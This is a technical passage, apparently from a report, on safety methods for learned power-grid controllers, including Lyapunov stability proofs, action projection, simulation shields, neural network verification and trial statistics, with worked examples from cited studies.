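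In a task with a simulated car, the controller broke a safety limit in 0.48% of episodes, compared with 48.47% for Lagrangian PPO, and earned a higher reward. On another task, it still broke the limit in 4.91% of episodes. In an emergency-braking problem, it stopped in time from all 15 starting points at a cost 1.05% above the optimum, while Lagrangian PPO failed from at least one. The method was not tested on a grid, but it might suit reserve, since a grid can be short of reserve for hours before anyone loses power. The designers would choose a sensitivity setting in s that determines how much more a national blackout counts than a small local one.

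All these methods allow some violations during training. These matter less for grid controllers, which usually train in simulators, than for robots that learn by moving around in the real world. Violations after training are the larger concern, and a penalty cannot rule them out at any weight.

### Limits in the structure of the controller

Designers can build a controller that cannot violate certain limits. Hussain and colleagues built their devices' power ratings into every learned controller they compared. If P and Q are a device's active and reactive power as fractions of its rating, then P² + Q² must not exceed 1. The neural network first chooses Q, and a formula then scales P so that it cannot exceed √(1 − Q²). With Q at 0.6, for example, P can be at most 0.8. A further calculation balances the power entering and leaving each device. The network doesn't have to learn these limits, and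 without this step the standard algorithms could not learn the task.

This works because whether a device stays within its rating depends only on its own output. Voltage and frequency also depend on the rest of the grid, so guaranteeing that they stay within limits requires an argument about how the grid responds.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, found such an argument for batteries and solar plants that respond to frequency. Each device measures the local frequency deviation ω and changes its output by an amount u(ω), where a positive u means less power. The argument requires u to be zero when ω is zero and to rise as ω rises, so the device adds power when the frequency is low and removes it when the frequency is high. In conventional controllers u follows a straight line, but a learned controller can follow a curve, for example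 one that is gentle for small deviations and steep for large ones. Cui and colleagues build the curve from straight segments and restrict the network so that no segment can slope downwards, however training adjusts it.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. It is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If it always falls, the system has to come to rest. For a single machine, the frequency follows

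M·dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω)

where M is the inertia, p is the surplus of generation over demand, and D is the natural response of machines and consumers. The frequency rests at the deviation ω* where the right-hand side is zero. Take V = ½M(ω − ω*)² as the energy. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*))

The first term is negative whenever ω differs from ω*. The two brackets in the second term always have the same sign because u rises with ω, so this term can only make V fall faster. If u fell as ω rose anywhere along its curve, V could grow.

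On a network with many machines, V also includes the energy in the angles between them, which act a little like stretched springs. Cui and colleagues prove that V then shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that a resting point exists, lines lose no energy, voltages stay constant, devices respond instantly, and the angles between connected points stay below 90 degrees. The Iberian blackout violated at least two of these assumptions, since the voltage rose sharply and Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

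Within these assumptions, the guarantee holds for any network layout and any amount of inertia. An inaccurate simulator could therefore make the learned response less efficient, but not unstable. Cui and colleagues tested the learned controllers in simulation, using a more detailed generator model than the proof covers. The controllers outperformed the best straight-line response and remained stable, while some controllers trained without the restriction became unstable. Some of those can appear stable in training and fail only in testing, which is why Cui and colleagues reject penalties as a way to ensure stability.

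A stable frequency can still be too low. Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 1,000 MW, and its machines and consumers respond with 500 MW for each hertz of deviation. If batteries add another 500 MW per hertz, the frequency settles at 49 Hz. If they add only 100 MW per hertz, it settles at about 48.3 Hz, below the 48.8 Hz at which British relays start to disconnect consumers. Both responses meet the stability condition, as would a response that the batteries had too little energy to sustain. Meeting it doesn't replace a requirement for reserve.

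Researchers have applied the same idea to voltage, with each plant absorbing more reactive power as its voltage rises. Spain's fixed power factor did not do this, because it tied a plant's reactive power to its output rather than its voltage. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) extends the method to plants that exchange measurements. Only their combined response then has to counteract voltage changes, which gives training more freedom than a separate condition on each plant. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) continues this work for small, self-contained grids.

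The approach suits fast controllers that turn a measured deviation into a correction. Tasks such as splitting a substation or deciding at noon which plants to run in the evening have no comparable direction for a correction, so their controllers need some other guarantee.

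## Checking each action before it is carried out

Engineers can also leave a learned controller unchanged and put a separate program between it and the grid. The program passes on, changes or rejects each action the controller proposes. This works even for tasks such as switching lines or committing plants, which have no stability proof like the one for frequency control.

There are two main designs. A projection replaces a proposed action with the nearest permitted one. A shield checks each proposed action, usually by simulating it, and substitutes a fallback if the action would break a limit.

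### Projection

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write the projection as

Φ(x, u) = argmin over v of ½‖v − u‖²

subject to s(x, v) ≤ 0

where x is the state of the grid, u is the proposed action and v is a possible replacement. The condition s(x, v) ≤ 0 means that v meets every limit. If u already does, the projection leaves it unchanged.

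Suppose the invented grid's 300 MW coal plant and 400 MW gas plant are both running and must produce 500 MW together. A controller trained to cut emissions proposes no coal power and 300 MW of gas power, 200 MW too little. Ignoring minimum outputs, the nearest dispatch that meets demand raises each plant by 100 MW, to 100 MW of coal and 400 MW of gas. Raising the coal plant alone by 200 MW would also meet demand, but the Euclidean distance from the proposal would be 200 MW instead of about 141 MW.

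The nearest permitted action isn't always a good one. If the controller proposes running neither plant, the projection sets both to 250 MW. This supplies everyone but emits 325 t an hour, 75 t more than the cleanest dispatch that also supplies everyone.

Projection can also make training harder. Proposals of 0, 100 or 200 MW from each plant all lead to 250 MW from each, so they earn the same reward, and the controller can't learn from it that 200 was closest. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction from the reward. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) warns that a network trained behind a projection may never learn to respect the limits and may therefore come to depend on the projection.

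A projection needs at least one permitted action. If demand is 500 MW, the gas plant can supply only 400 MW, and the coal plant is off and takes hours to start, the projection has no solution. Markgraf and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if it can be followed by actions that keep the grid within its limits from then on. This definition could have forbidden turning the coal plant off hours earlier.

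Computing time is another difficulty, because projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. Many designs simplify the limits to linear functions of the action. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) cautions that this simplification can be inaccurate on highly non-linear systems and can still leave a lot of computation.

For economic dispatch, *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) replaces the projection with simple formulas that are faster to compute. If a neural network proposes too little power, the first formula moves every plant the same fraction of the way to its maximum. In the example, the proposal is 200 MW short and the plants have 400 MW of room, so each moves halfway, to 150 MW of coal and 350 MW of gas. Another formula then shifts output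 between plants until there is enough reserve. Line limits remain soft constraints, so the resulting dispatch can still exceed them.

*Optimization Learning* (2025) reports tests of this method on six grids with 300 to 30,000 connection points. A plain neural network never met the power balance. A network that used the two formulas and was trained without solved examples had an average cost 0.2% to 1.7% above the optimum, and it handled 256 cases in about 5 to 10 milliseconds. The formulas find a dispatch that meets the balance and reserve requirements whenever one exists, but they adjust only plants that are already available.

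### Shields

A grid layout has no obvious "nearest" alternative, so shields are more common in controllers that switch lines. A shield copies the current state of the grid into a simulator, applies the proposed action there and compares the result with a list of limits. If the result breaks none of the limits, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes a fallback, such as doing nothing.

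The shield can check a proposed action without any information about how the controller chose it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced a method for building shields automatically from formal safety rules, describes this as the main advantage of shielding, because a simple check can restrain a very complicated controller. According to the same paper, the main drawback is that designers need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

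### Limits on changes and return to a conventional controller

Some safeguards need no simulation, such as a limit on how quickly a controller can change a plant's output. If the limit were 50 MW every five minutes, shutting down a 400 MW gas plant would take 40 minutes, which gives operators time to notice. But the limit would also slow useful responses, and it would not stop a controller from gradually withholding the plant's output.

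The limit can also follow what a plant is able to do. Krame Kadurha and colleagues calculate how far each plant can be turned down in one step as

min(P − Pmin, R)

where P is its output, Pmin its minimum output and R the most it can ramp down in that time. A plant producing 200 MW with a minimum of 180 MW can drop by only 20 MW, even if it could ramp by 50. When they removed the dispatch program that respects these margins, the number of runs that ended because plants could not deliver the requested changes rose from 7 to 14 out of 764.

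An idle rule, which keeps the learned controller from acting while the grid looks healthy, is also a safeguard. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes a controller with such a rule. But the rule can prevent necessary preparation, because a grid that looks healthy at noon can still need a plant started for the evening.

A more elaborate design returns control to a conventional controller when the learned one is about to cause trouble. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, did this for the voltage of a solar plant on a small simulated grid. They used a function h(x) that is negative in every unsafe state, and proved that the conventional controller never lets it become negative once it is positive. Before each action u, their program estimates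 what h will be one step later and switches to the conventional controller if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

where ĥ is the estimate and λ is the largest possible error of the approximation. It also switches if the grid is too close to its operating limits for the error bound to hold.

To test the switch, Damare and colleagues used a controller that steadily raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the program took control about three steps, or nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have left its permitted range, so the check was not overly cautious. The switch never triggered in ordinary runs, and the learned controller brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the conventional controller.

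Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, bases the switch on unfamiliarity instead. Several versions of a neural network predict the future reward of the proposed action, and if their predictions differ too much, a conventional optimal power flow program takes over. This could help in conditions unlike those in training, but it gives little protection against a misspecified objective. A controller trained to leave a coal plant off to save emissions may have done so thousands of times, and the networks would all predict a high reward for it.

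### Malik's experiments in Grid2Op

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield on two types of controller trained with PPO on a 14-substation grid. The flat controller chooses grid actions directly, and the hierarchical one has a high-level policy that chooses a goal for the network's layout. Malik ran each with and without the shield, but did not include all four variants in every test.

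The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. According to the paper's main text, the shield then substitutes the most similar safe action, but according to the appendix, it does nothing, and the only actions available are doing nothing and disconnecting a single line. The results therefore concern overloaded lines and provide little evidence about withheld generation.

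An episode lasts at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours. A peak loading of 1 means the most heavily loaded line reached its limit.

| Test | Controller | Average steps | Average peak loading | Rejected actions per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal conditions | Flat | 164.3 | 0.92 | Not given |
| | Flat, shielded | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not given |
| | Random safe actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not given |
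| Forced line outage | Flat | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Flat, shielded | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical, shielded | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Flat | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchical, shielded | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The improvement in normal conditions may be partly luck. Malik averaged over 30 episodes but does not report how much their lengths varied. If the standard deviation were 60 steps, a gap of 23 steps or more would appear by chance about 13% of the time. The outage results come from only 20 episodes, but the 108-step gap between the two flat controllers is unlikely to be due to chance.

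It is less clear what the shield adds to the hierarchical controller, because Malik did not report results for that controller without a shield in this test. During outages the shield rejected one of the controller's actions only once every four episodes, so most of the controller's performance probably came from the hierarchy.

The large-grid test shows little difference between the designs, because every variant lasted the full 200 steps, including the flat controller that Malik considers too brittle for such use. The hierarchical controller's peak loading was lower with the shield, but the shield-only variant's was slightly higher than the flat controller's. These averages probably rest on five episodes each, the paper's default. The paper reports 12.4 rejections for the full design on this grid in one table and 10.0 in another. It also describes the grid as having 118 buses but only 59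 lines, which is too few to connect them all.

### What the guarantee depends on

In the outage tests, safety depended on the controller behind the shield, which contradicts Malik's description of safety as enforced at every step, "independent of policy quality or training distribution". With the shield on, the flat controller's peak loading averaged 1.14, well above the limit that the shield was supposed to enforce. The overloads were probably avoidable, because the hierarchical controller faced the same kind of outage and averaged 0.85.

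A shield can guarantee safety under stricter conditions. Let S be a set of safe states, and suppose that from any state in S the fallback keeps the grid in S, whatever disturbance occurs. If the shield passes only actions that also keep the grid in S, then a grid that starts in S stays there, whatever the controller proposes. Damare and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. Malik's shield checks only that no line is overloaded after one step, so it can pass an action that leads to a state from which doing nothing is no longer safe.

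The argument also requires an accurate simulator. According to Grid2Op's *Simulator* documentation, one of its simulators ignores time, so batteries never run down, and it doesn't disconnect overloaded lines or include attacks. Grid operators' models have gaps too. A shield using AEMO's models of the South Australian wind farms could not have predicted the loss of wind power that led to the 2016 blackout.

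Simulating further ahead helps with harm that takes time to develop. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller normally simulates ten minutes ahead. If a line is overloaded and the chosen action would not last 40 minutes in simulation, the controller looks for one that lasts longer. This raised the number of completed runs from 688 to 706 out of 764. The longer simulation didn't always help, as 34 runs succeeded only with it and 16 only without it.

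A controller that meets one limit may still violate others. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes tests with operating data from the East China Grid. In these tests, three controllers solved every frequency problem but left overloaded lines in 68, 86 and 16 cases, respectively.

The fallback action must also be safe. The usual fallback is to do nothing, but that failed in most of Krame Kadurha and colleagues' scenarios.

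### How a shield can miss withheld reserve

In the earlier reserve example, the gas plant can supply all 300 MW that the grid needs, and a controller proposes turning off the slow-starting coal plant. If no line is near its limit, a shield that checks only line loading allows this action, even if wind power is likely to drop by 200 MW that evening.

A check on reserve would catch it. Using the formula in *Optimization Learning*, the shortage is

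R − Σᵢ min(rᵢ, Uᵢ − pᵢ)

where R is the required reserve, rᵢ the most that plant i can add in time, Uᵢ its highest output and pᵢ its present output. A plant that is off and slow to start adds nothing. Suppose R is 200 MW, and the gas plant can add up to 200 MW in time and the coal plant up to 100 MW. With the coal plant off, the gas plant has only 100 MW to spare, so the grid is 100 MW short and the shield rejects the action. With the coal plant at its minimum of 100 MW and the gas plant at 200 MW, the two can add 300 MW, which is enough.

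Krame Kadurha and colleagues found a similar undetected shortage in simulation, but of room to reduce output rather than raise it. In runs that failed because plants could not deliver the requested changes, the plants could reduce their combined output by a median of 79 MW at the end of the run, compared with 151 MW in completed runs. Peak line loading did not reveal the shortage. Only seven runs failed in this way, and a rule meant to preserve room for reductions had no clear effect.

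The fallback needs to change as well. If the shield rejects a shutdown and does nothing else, the coal plant stays on, which is what the grid needs. But if the plant is already off and the controller proposes leaving it off, doing nothing leaves it off too. The shield must therefore be able to start the plant, and it must use forecasts to run the check hours ahead, while there is still time for the plant to start.

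### The cost of adding more checks

Engineers can add missing checks to a shield without retraining the controller, which is an advantage over changing the reward. They can base these checks on operators' existing written requirements for reserve and for surviving the loss of a component. But someone still has to know that a check is missing, and each one takes time or money.

The grid that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used has 186 lines and 62 generators. Checking one action against the N−1 rule on this grid takes 249 simulations, one for the loss of each line or generator and one for the intact grid. If each simulation takes 10 milliseconds, checking one action takes about 2.5 seconds. Checking 200 possible actions would take more than eight minutes, longer than the five-minute step.

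Engineers can shorten this check by doing a rough calculation first. When one line is disconnected, Krame Kadurha and colleagues estimate the new flow on a second line by adding a fixed share of the lost line's flow to the second line's existing flow. If a line carrying 300 MW goes out and 40% of its flow moves to a neighbour carrying 350 MW, the neighbour ends up with 470 MW. The researchers then simulate only the promising options in full. Shortcuts like this help keep their controller fast, and its slowest decision took 10.2 seconds. However, the full simulations left out unexpected line failures.

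More checks also make a controller more cautious, and a fixed reserve requirement wastes fuel on calm days. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* suggests testing each action under increasing stress instead, such as demand raised in steps of about 1% up to 10%, and choosing the one that withstands the most stress. Designers must still decide how much stress is realistic.

Setting a requirement too low is especially risky when the controller's objective is wrong. If extra reserve causes emissions, a controller that minimises emissions will tend to keep only the reserve the shield requires. Even a small error in the forecast or the requirement can then leave the grid short.

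## Proving and testing how a controller behaves

A shield checks one proposed action at a time. Before a learned controller goes into service, engineers can also study how it would act in situations that have not yet occurred. They can verify it, which means proving that it meets a stated property for every input in a given range, or test it on a sample of inputs.

### The worst violation over a range of inputs

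A trained neural network is a fixed formula f, so its worst behaviour over a range of inputs X is a number that engineers can in principle calculate:

ν = max over x in X of max(0, f(x) − c)

Here c is the limit on the output, such as the highest permitted voltage. X could be every combination of demands between 60% and 100% of their normal values. If ν is zero, the network never exceeds the limit within X. The largest violation found in testing is a lower bound on ν, because an untested input might cause a larger one. A verifier, the program that looks for a proof, calculates an upper bound on ν.

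Many networks consist mainly of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Take a network with two such units and one input x between −1 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The output is the size of x without its sign, so its true maximum is 1. Suppose the limit is 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum at 2. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but the method does not account for both units depending on the same x. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method cannot prove that the network is safe, even though it is.

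Interval bounds can certify the limit of 1.5 only if the range is split, for example at zero. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is always zero, so the output is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is always zero, so the output is again at most 1. The limit therefore holds over the whole range. Any other split point between −0.5 and 0.5 would also work.

Linear bound propagation limits each unit's output from above and below with linear functions of x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, giving an upper bound of exactly 1 without splitting the problem into pieces. In larger networks, the gaps between the linear bounds and the true outputs add up from layer to layer, so verifiers usually combine linear bounds with splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*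 (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading verifier that works this way and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

Mixed-integer methods find the exact maximum. For a unit with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, they describe the output a with a switch b that is either 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·b, a ≤ z − l(1 − b)

With b = 1 the output equals z, and with b = 0 it is zero. In the example, a solver tries the combinations of two switches and finds a maximum of 1. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) introduced this approach to power systems. It verified networks that classify a grid's state as safe or unsafe, using test grids with 9 to 162 buses.

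The amount of computation grows quickly because n switches have 2ⁿ combinations. A network with 300 units has about 10⁹⁰ combinations, and although solvers can rule out most of them without trying them, no known method is fast for every network. Splitting inputs has the same problem, since halving the range of each of 20 inputs creates about a million pieces. A single pass of linear bounds takes little computation even for a large network, but the bounds tend to be looser, so the verifier has to split more.

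### Training a network to have better worst-case bounds

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used these bounds both during and after training. Their networks take every consumer's demand as input and approximate the cheapest way to run the grid. Like GENCO, such a network could serve as a controller.

The researchers compared two neural network designs. The first, called the power network, outputs the generator settings, and a conventional solver then calculates the line flows and the remaining voltages. The second, called the voltage network, outputs the voltage at every bus, and all the other quantities follow by formula. The verifier can therefore check every limit for the voltage network, but only the generator limits for the power network.

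Ordinary training penalises violations only in the training examples. Giraud and colleagues also penalised the upper bounds on violations that linear bound propagation gives for the whole input range. They began with voltages and line currents and added generator output later, because power is voltage times current and its bounds are loose until the voltage and current bounds are tight. After training, they ran a slower, more precise verifier for up to 100 seconds on the smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones.

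The table shows certified bounds for the voltage networks, first with ordinary training and then with worst-case training. The bounds are in per unit, a scale on which 1 is the normal voltage or, for power, usually 100 MW.

| Grid | Generator output beyond its limit | Voltage beyond its limit | Training time, hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 1.39 → 1.55 |
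| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 1.33 → 1.51 |
| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.94 → 7.95 |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 19.88 → 28.32 |

Worst-case training also eliminated line-flow violations on the smallest grid and reduced the bounds on violations by a factor of at least seven on the others. It increased training time by at most 42%.

The reductions overstate the improvement because the original bounds were extremely loose. A violation of 3,820 per unit would be about 382,000 MW, on a grid whose total demand is 13,218 MW. In 5,000 test cases, the largest generator violation on that grid was 0.75 per unit with ordinary training and 0.76 with worst-case training. Worst-case training therefore made the network much easier to verify, but there is little sign that the network behaved better in ordinary cases.

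The remaining bounds are also too large for use on a real grid. Operators typically keep voltages within about 5% of normal, and a bound of 0.35 allows a voltage up to 35 percentage points beyond the limit. A simple program could cut generator settings back to their limits, but operators cannot set line flows or most voltages directly. The penalty also applies to the average generator rather than the worst one. On the 118-bus grid, over 70% of the generator bounds were below 0.5% of the unit's capacity, but one was 10.83%.

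Verifiers do better over narrower ranges. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 69 optimal power flow problems, each of which varies demand around one known situation. The best verifier settled 68 of them, proving 62 properties and finding violations of six, with an average time limit of ten minutes. These figures do not show how often such networks are safe, because the designers of the problems had adjusted the ranges and tolerances to make violations hard to find with a simple search.

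Verifiers can also be wrong. Across the competition's main track, one unfinished tool gave 955 incorrect or unsupported answers, another tool gave 94, and the winner gave one. Rounding in computer arithmetic can determine the answer when a case is close to a limit. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

### Proofs about behaviour over time

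A proof about a single output establishes little about a sequence of outputs. Suppose a verifier proves that a controller never draws more than the rated 50 MW from a 100 MWh battery. The controller can still empty a full battery in two hours, leaving no energy for the third.

A proof about the grid's behavior over time needs a model of how the grid responds to the controller. One method, reachability analysis, calculates which states the grid could be in after each step. Loose bounds are a bigger problem here because they compound from one step to the next. Suppose a frequency deviation x starts between −1 and 1, and the controller removes half of it at each step. Interval bounds treat x and the correction 0.5x as unrelated, so they give a range of −1.5 to 1.5 after one step and about −58 to 58 after ten. The true range after ten steps is about −0.001 to 0.001.

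Another method avoids following the steps by finding a function B, called a barrier certificate, and a threshold δ such that

- B(x) ≤ δ in every state where the grid might start
- B(x) > δ in every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ δ, then B is also at most δ one step later, whatever disturbance occurs

The grid then starts below the threshold and can never cross it, so it never becomes unsafe. The verifier has to check only one step, but for every state below the threshold. Lyapunov functions, which Cui and colleagues used to prove that frequency settles, also reduce a question about all future time to a condition on the present state.

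These conditions are hard to verify even for small systems. One problem set in the 2026 competition concerned the stability of systems with learned controllers. It used only six input variables and a network of 275 parameters. Two of the 13 tools settled all 80 cases, but the others proved none of the properties.

The difficulty grows with the number of variables. Dividing ten variables into ten intervals each creates ten billion cells to check. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) avoids this growth for systems in which a higher state now never leads to a lower state later. The worst point of a cell is then its upper corner, so checking that point can cover the whole cell. The paper certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables. The method also requires that any state higher than an unsafe one is unsafe too. This condition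 suits an upper limit, but it does not directly fit voltage, which has both an upper and a lower limit.

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) combines reachability analysis with a projection that corrects an existing controller's commands, and uses them to certify the safety of a grid's frequency and voltage. The analysis covers the controller, the projection and the grid together. Many earlier proofs could not cover voltages because they used simplified models that left out the network's equations. The paper keeps these equations and certifies safety on a two-area grid and a 39-bus grid, for a stated class of forecast errors. The existing controllers were conventional. The proof also excludes moments when equipment reaches a hard limit or switches, which are common in a serious disturbance.

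Like Cui and colleagues' result, *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* concerns a learned controller, in this case a neural network that makes wind turbines release energy from their spinning rotors when the frequency drops. The researchers trained it to imitate an optimisation program, under a condition that guarantees stability on a simplified model. In a detailed simulation of a small grid with two diesel generators, a 0.75 MW disturbance lowered the frequency to about 59.35 Hz without the network and to about 59.5 Hz, the lower limit, with it.

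Stability and staying within the limit are separate properties. On the simplified model, the frequency dipped slightly below the limit in some runs because the network did not imitate the program perfectly, even though the proof of stability still held. A simpler controller, trained without the stability condition, kept the first dip within the limit, but the frequency then began to diverge. A test that stopped after the first dip would therefore have passed this controller.

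### Testing with history, failures and rare weather

Albustami and colleagues point out that operators usually validate controllers by simulating a few failures, which cannot prove that a controller is safe in untested states. But a test can use a far more detailed model than a proof can, and can even run on real equipment.

Engineers often start testing a controller by replaying recorded demand, wind and sunshine. They cannot replay the recorded line flows, because if the controller takes a different switching action at 9:00 from the one in the record, the flows at 9:05 change. A simulator has to recalculate them, so any difference between the simulator and the grid affects the result.

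It is practical to test a controller against each possible failure on its own before it goes into service. The competition grid that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used has 248 such failures. Testing each one in every hour of a year takes about 2.2 million simulations, or six hours at 10 milliseconds each. Testing every pair of failures would take about a month on the same computer. These estimates cover only the first moments after each failure, and simulating the hours that follow would take much longer. The tests also have to include failures with a common cause, such as the nine wind farms that cut their output together in South Australia.

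Records contain few examples of rare weather. If a cold, windless week happens once in 20 years on average, ten years of records have a 60% chance of containing none. Engineers therefore have to construct such weeks, for example by scaling down the wind in a cold week that did happen.

Pan and colleagues show why ordinary conditions are a weak test of a controller. In their simulated local network, every method, including doing nothing, had no voltage violations, or almost none, on ordinary test cases. In a tightened version of the test, doing nothing led to violations in 8.73 of 48 steps on average, compared with 5.97 for a conventional voltage rule and 4.91 for the best learned controllers. A learned controller trained with a Lagrangian penalty averaged 7.94, worse than the conventional rule.

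### Hostile inputs, real equipment and trials without authority

A controller can also receive wrong measurements, and an attacker may choose the errors to do the most harm. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, tested learned voltage controllers with measurement errors of up to 5%. On a 39-bus grid, random errors did not lower the average reward of a controller trained with PPO, but deliberately chosen ones lowered it from −2.91 to −15.44. The reward of a conventional, model-based controller fell only from −1.41 to −2.44. Testing with random noise alone can therefore miss a serious weakness. A proof that covers every error of up to 5% would also cover those an attacker chooses.

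Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect real equipment to a simulated grid that runs in real time. They can reveal delays, communication faults and other problems that do not occur in a pure simulation. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) recommends such tests for relays, controllers and storage before engineers connect them to a grid. *Experimental Multi-site Testbed for Advanced Control and Optimization of Hybrid Energy Systems* (2025) describes a set-up with a real control card, two real batteries and a real-time simulator. The simulator sends the card the output of a solar plant. This output can change by 56% of the plant's capacity in a minute, but the grid's limit is 10%, so the card uses the batteries to smooth it. The card runs a hand-written averaging rule, but engineers could test a learned controller in the same way.

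The last step before giving a controller authority is shadow mode, in which it receives real measurements and proposes actions, but nobody carries them out. This tests the controller in real weather at no risk to consumers. But it encounters only situations that the operators' actions have produced, so the trial doesn't show how it would cope if its own actions had put the grid in an unusual state.

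Shadow mode can still reveal withheld generation if engineers follow up each proposal. Suppose the controller proposes at noon to turn off a slow-starting coal plant. In the evening, engineers can compare the actual drop in wind with the capacity that would have been left without the plant. Counting only how often the operators agreed with the controller would be less useful, because the controller's proposal may be better when they disagree, and the dangerous cases are rare.

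### How many trials are enough

If a controller fails in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one trial a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 months |
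| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 82 years |

Engineers need 299 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, or 473 trials if the controller fails once.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the conditions in which the controller will work. The 2,016 five-minute steps in a week amount to far fewer than 2,016 independent trials, because the weather and the state of the grid change little from one step to the next. Hussain and colleagues tested their controllers on eight days. If each day counts as one trial, even eight days without a violation would only rule out daily failure rates above 31%.

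Running a controller in shadow mode for 82 years is impractical, so evidence about rare failures has to come mostly from simulation. A computer can simulate 30,000 days, but the result applies only to the simulator and the mix of weather and failures its designers chose. If they left out a kind of failure, more trials will not reveal it. Engineers also have to restart the count whenever they retrain the controller, and they need new scenarios if they used the old ones to improve it.

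### Choosing a property that would reveal a wrong objective

A proof or test won't detect a misspecified objective if it checks the wrong property. In the earlier reserve example, a controller that minimises emissions keeps the slow-starting coal plant off. The competition's optimal power flow problems have four kinds of property: supply equals demand, and lines, voltages and generators stay within their limits. If no line is overloaded, this controller satisfies all four. A verifier could prove that it does, and the grid would still be short of power when the wind dropped.

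Giraud and colleagues' results include a milder case. A voltage network's output implies a demand at each bus, which may differ from the real demand. On the 793-bus grid, worst-case training improved the certified bounds but lowered the match for individual loads from 89.5% to 84.9%. The bounds covered voltages, lines and generators, but not whether each consumer received the right amount of power.

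A property that would catch withheld reserve is that, for every state x in the range,

Σᵢ min(rᵢ, Uᵢ − pᵢ(x)) ≥ R

This applies the reserve check from the last section, with the same symbols, to a whole range of states instead of one proposed action. Each term is the reserve that one running plant can supply in time. Existing verifiers can handle the minimum because it equals rᵢ − ReLU(rᵢ − Uᵢ + pᵢ). With only the gas plant running, and r and R both 200 MW, the property holds as long as the plant produces 200 MW or less. If the range includes an output of 300 MW, the verifier finds a shortage of 100 MW and returns that state as a counterexample.

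Another useful property is that the controller never sheds load avoidably. "Never shed load" would be too strict, since no controller can serve demand that exceeds all available capacity. The property is instead

s(x) ≤ s*(x)

where s is the demand the controller leaves unserved and s* is the least that any permitted dispatch could leave unserved. If the invented grid has 500 MW of wind, its two plants can add 700 MW. At a demand of 1,300 MW, s* is therefore 100 MW, and shedding that amount is acceptable. At 1,000 MW, s* is zero, so the program that ran neither plant and shed 500 MW would fail at once. On a grid with line limits, s* is itself the solution of an optimisation problem, which makes a proof harder. In a simulated test, engineers can simply run a conventional solver alongside the controller and compare the two results.

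If the controller turned the coal plant off at noon, this comparison has to start at noon, while the plant is still available. By six o'clock, no dispatch may be able to serve everyone, and a check starting then would count the shedding as unavoidable. The comparison should also use the forecasts available at noon, because with perfect hindsight a reasonable decision followed by bad luck would look like a fault. Proving such a property would mean covering many hours of plant starts and uncertain weather. The frequency and voltage proofs described above cover much faster responses and do not address which plants to start.

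## Human authority, records and legal duties

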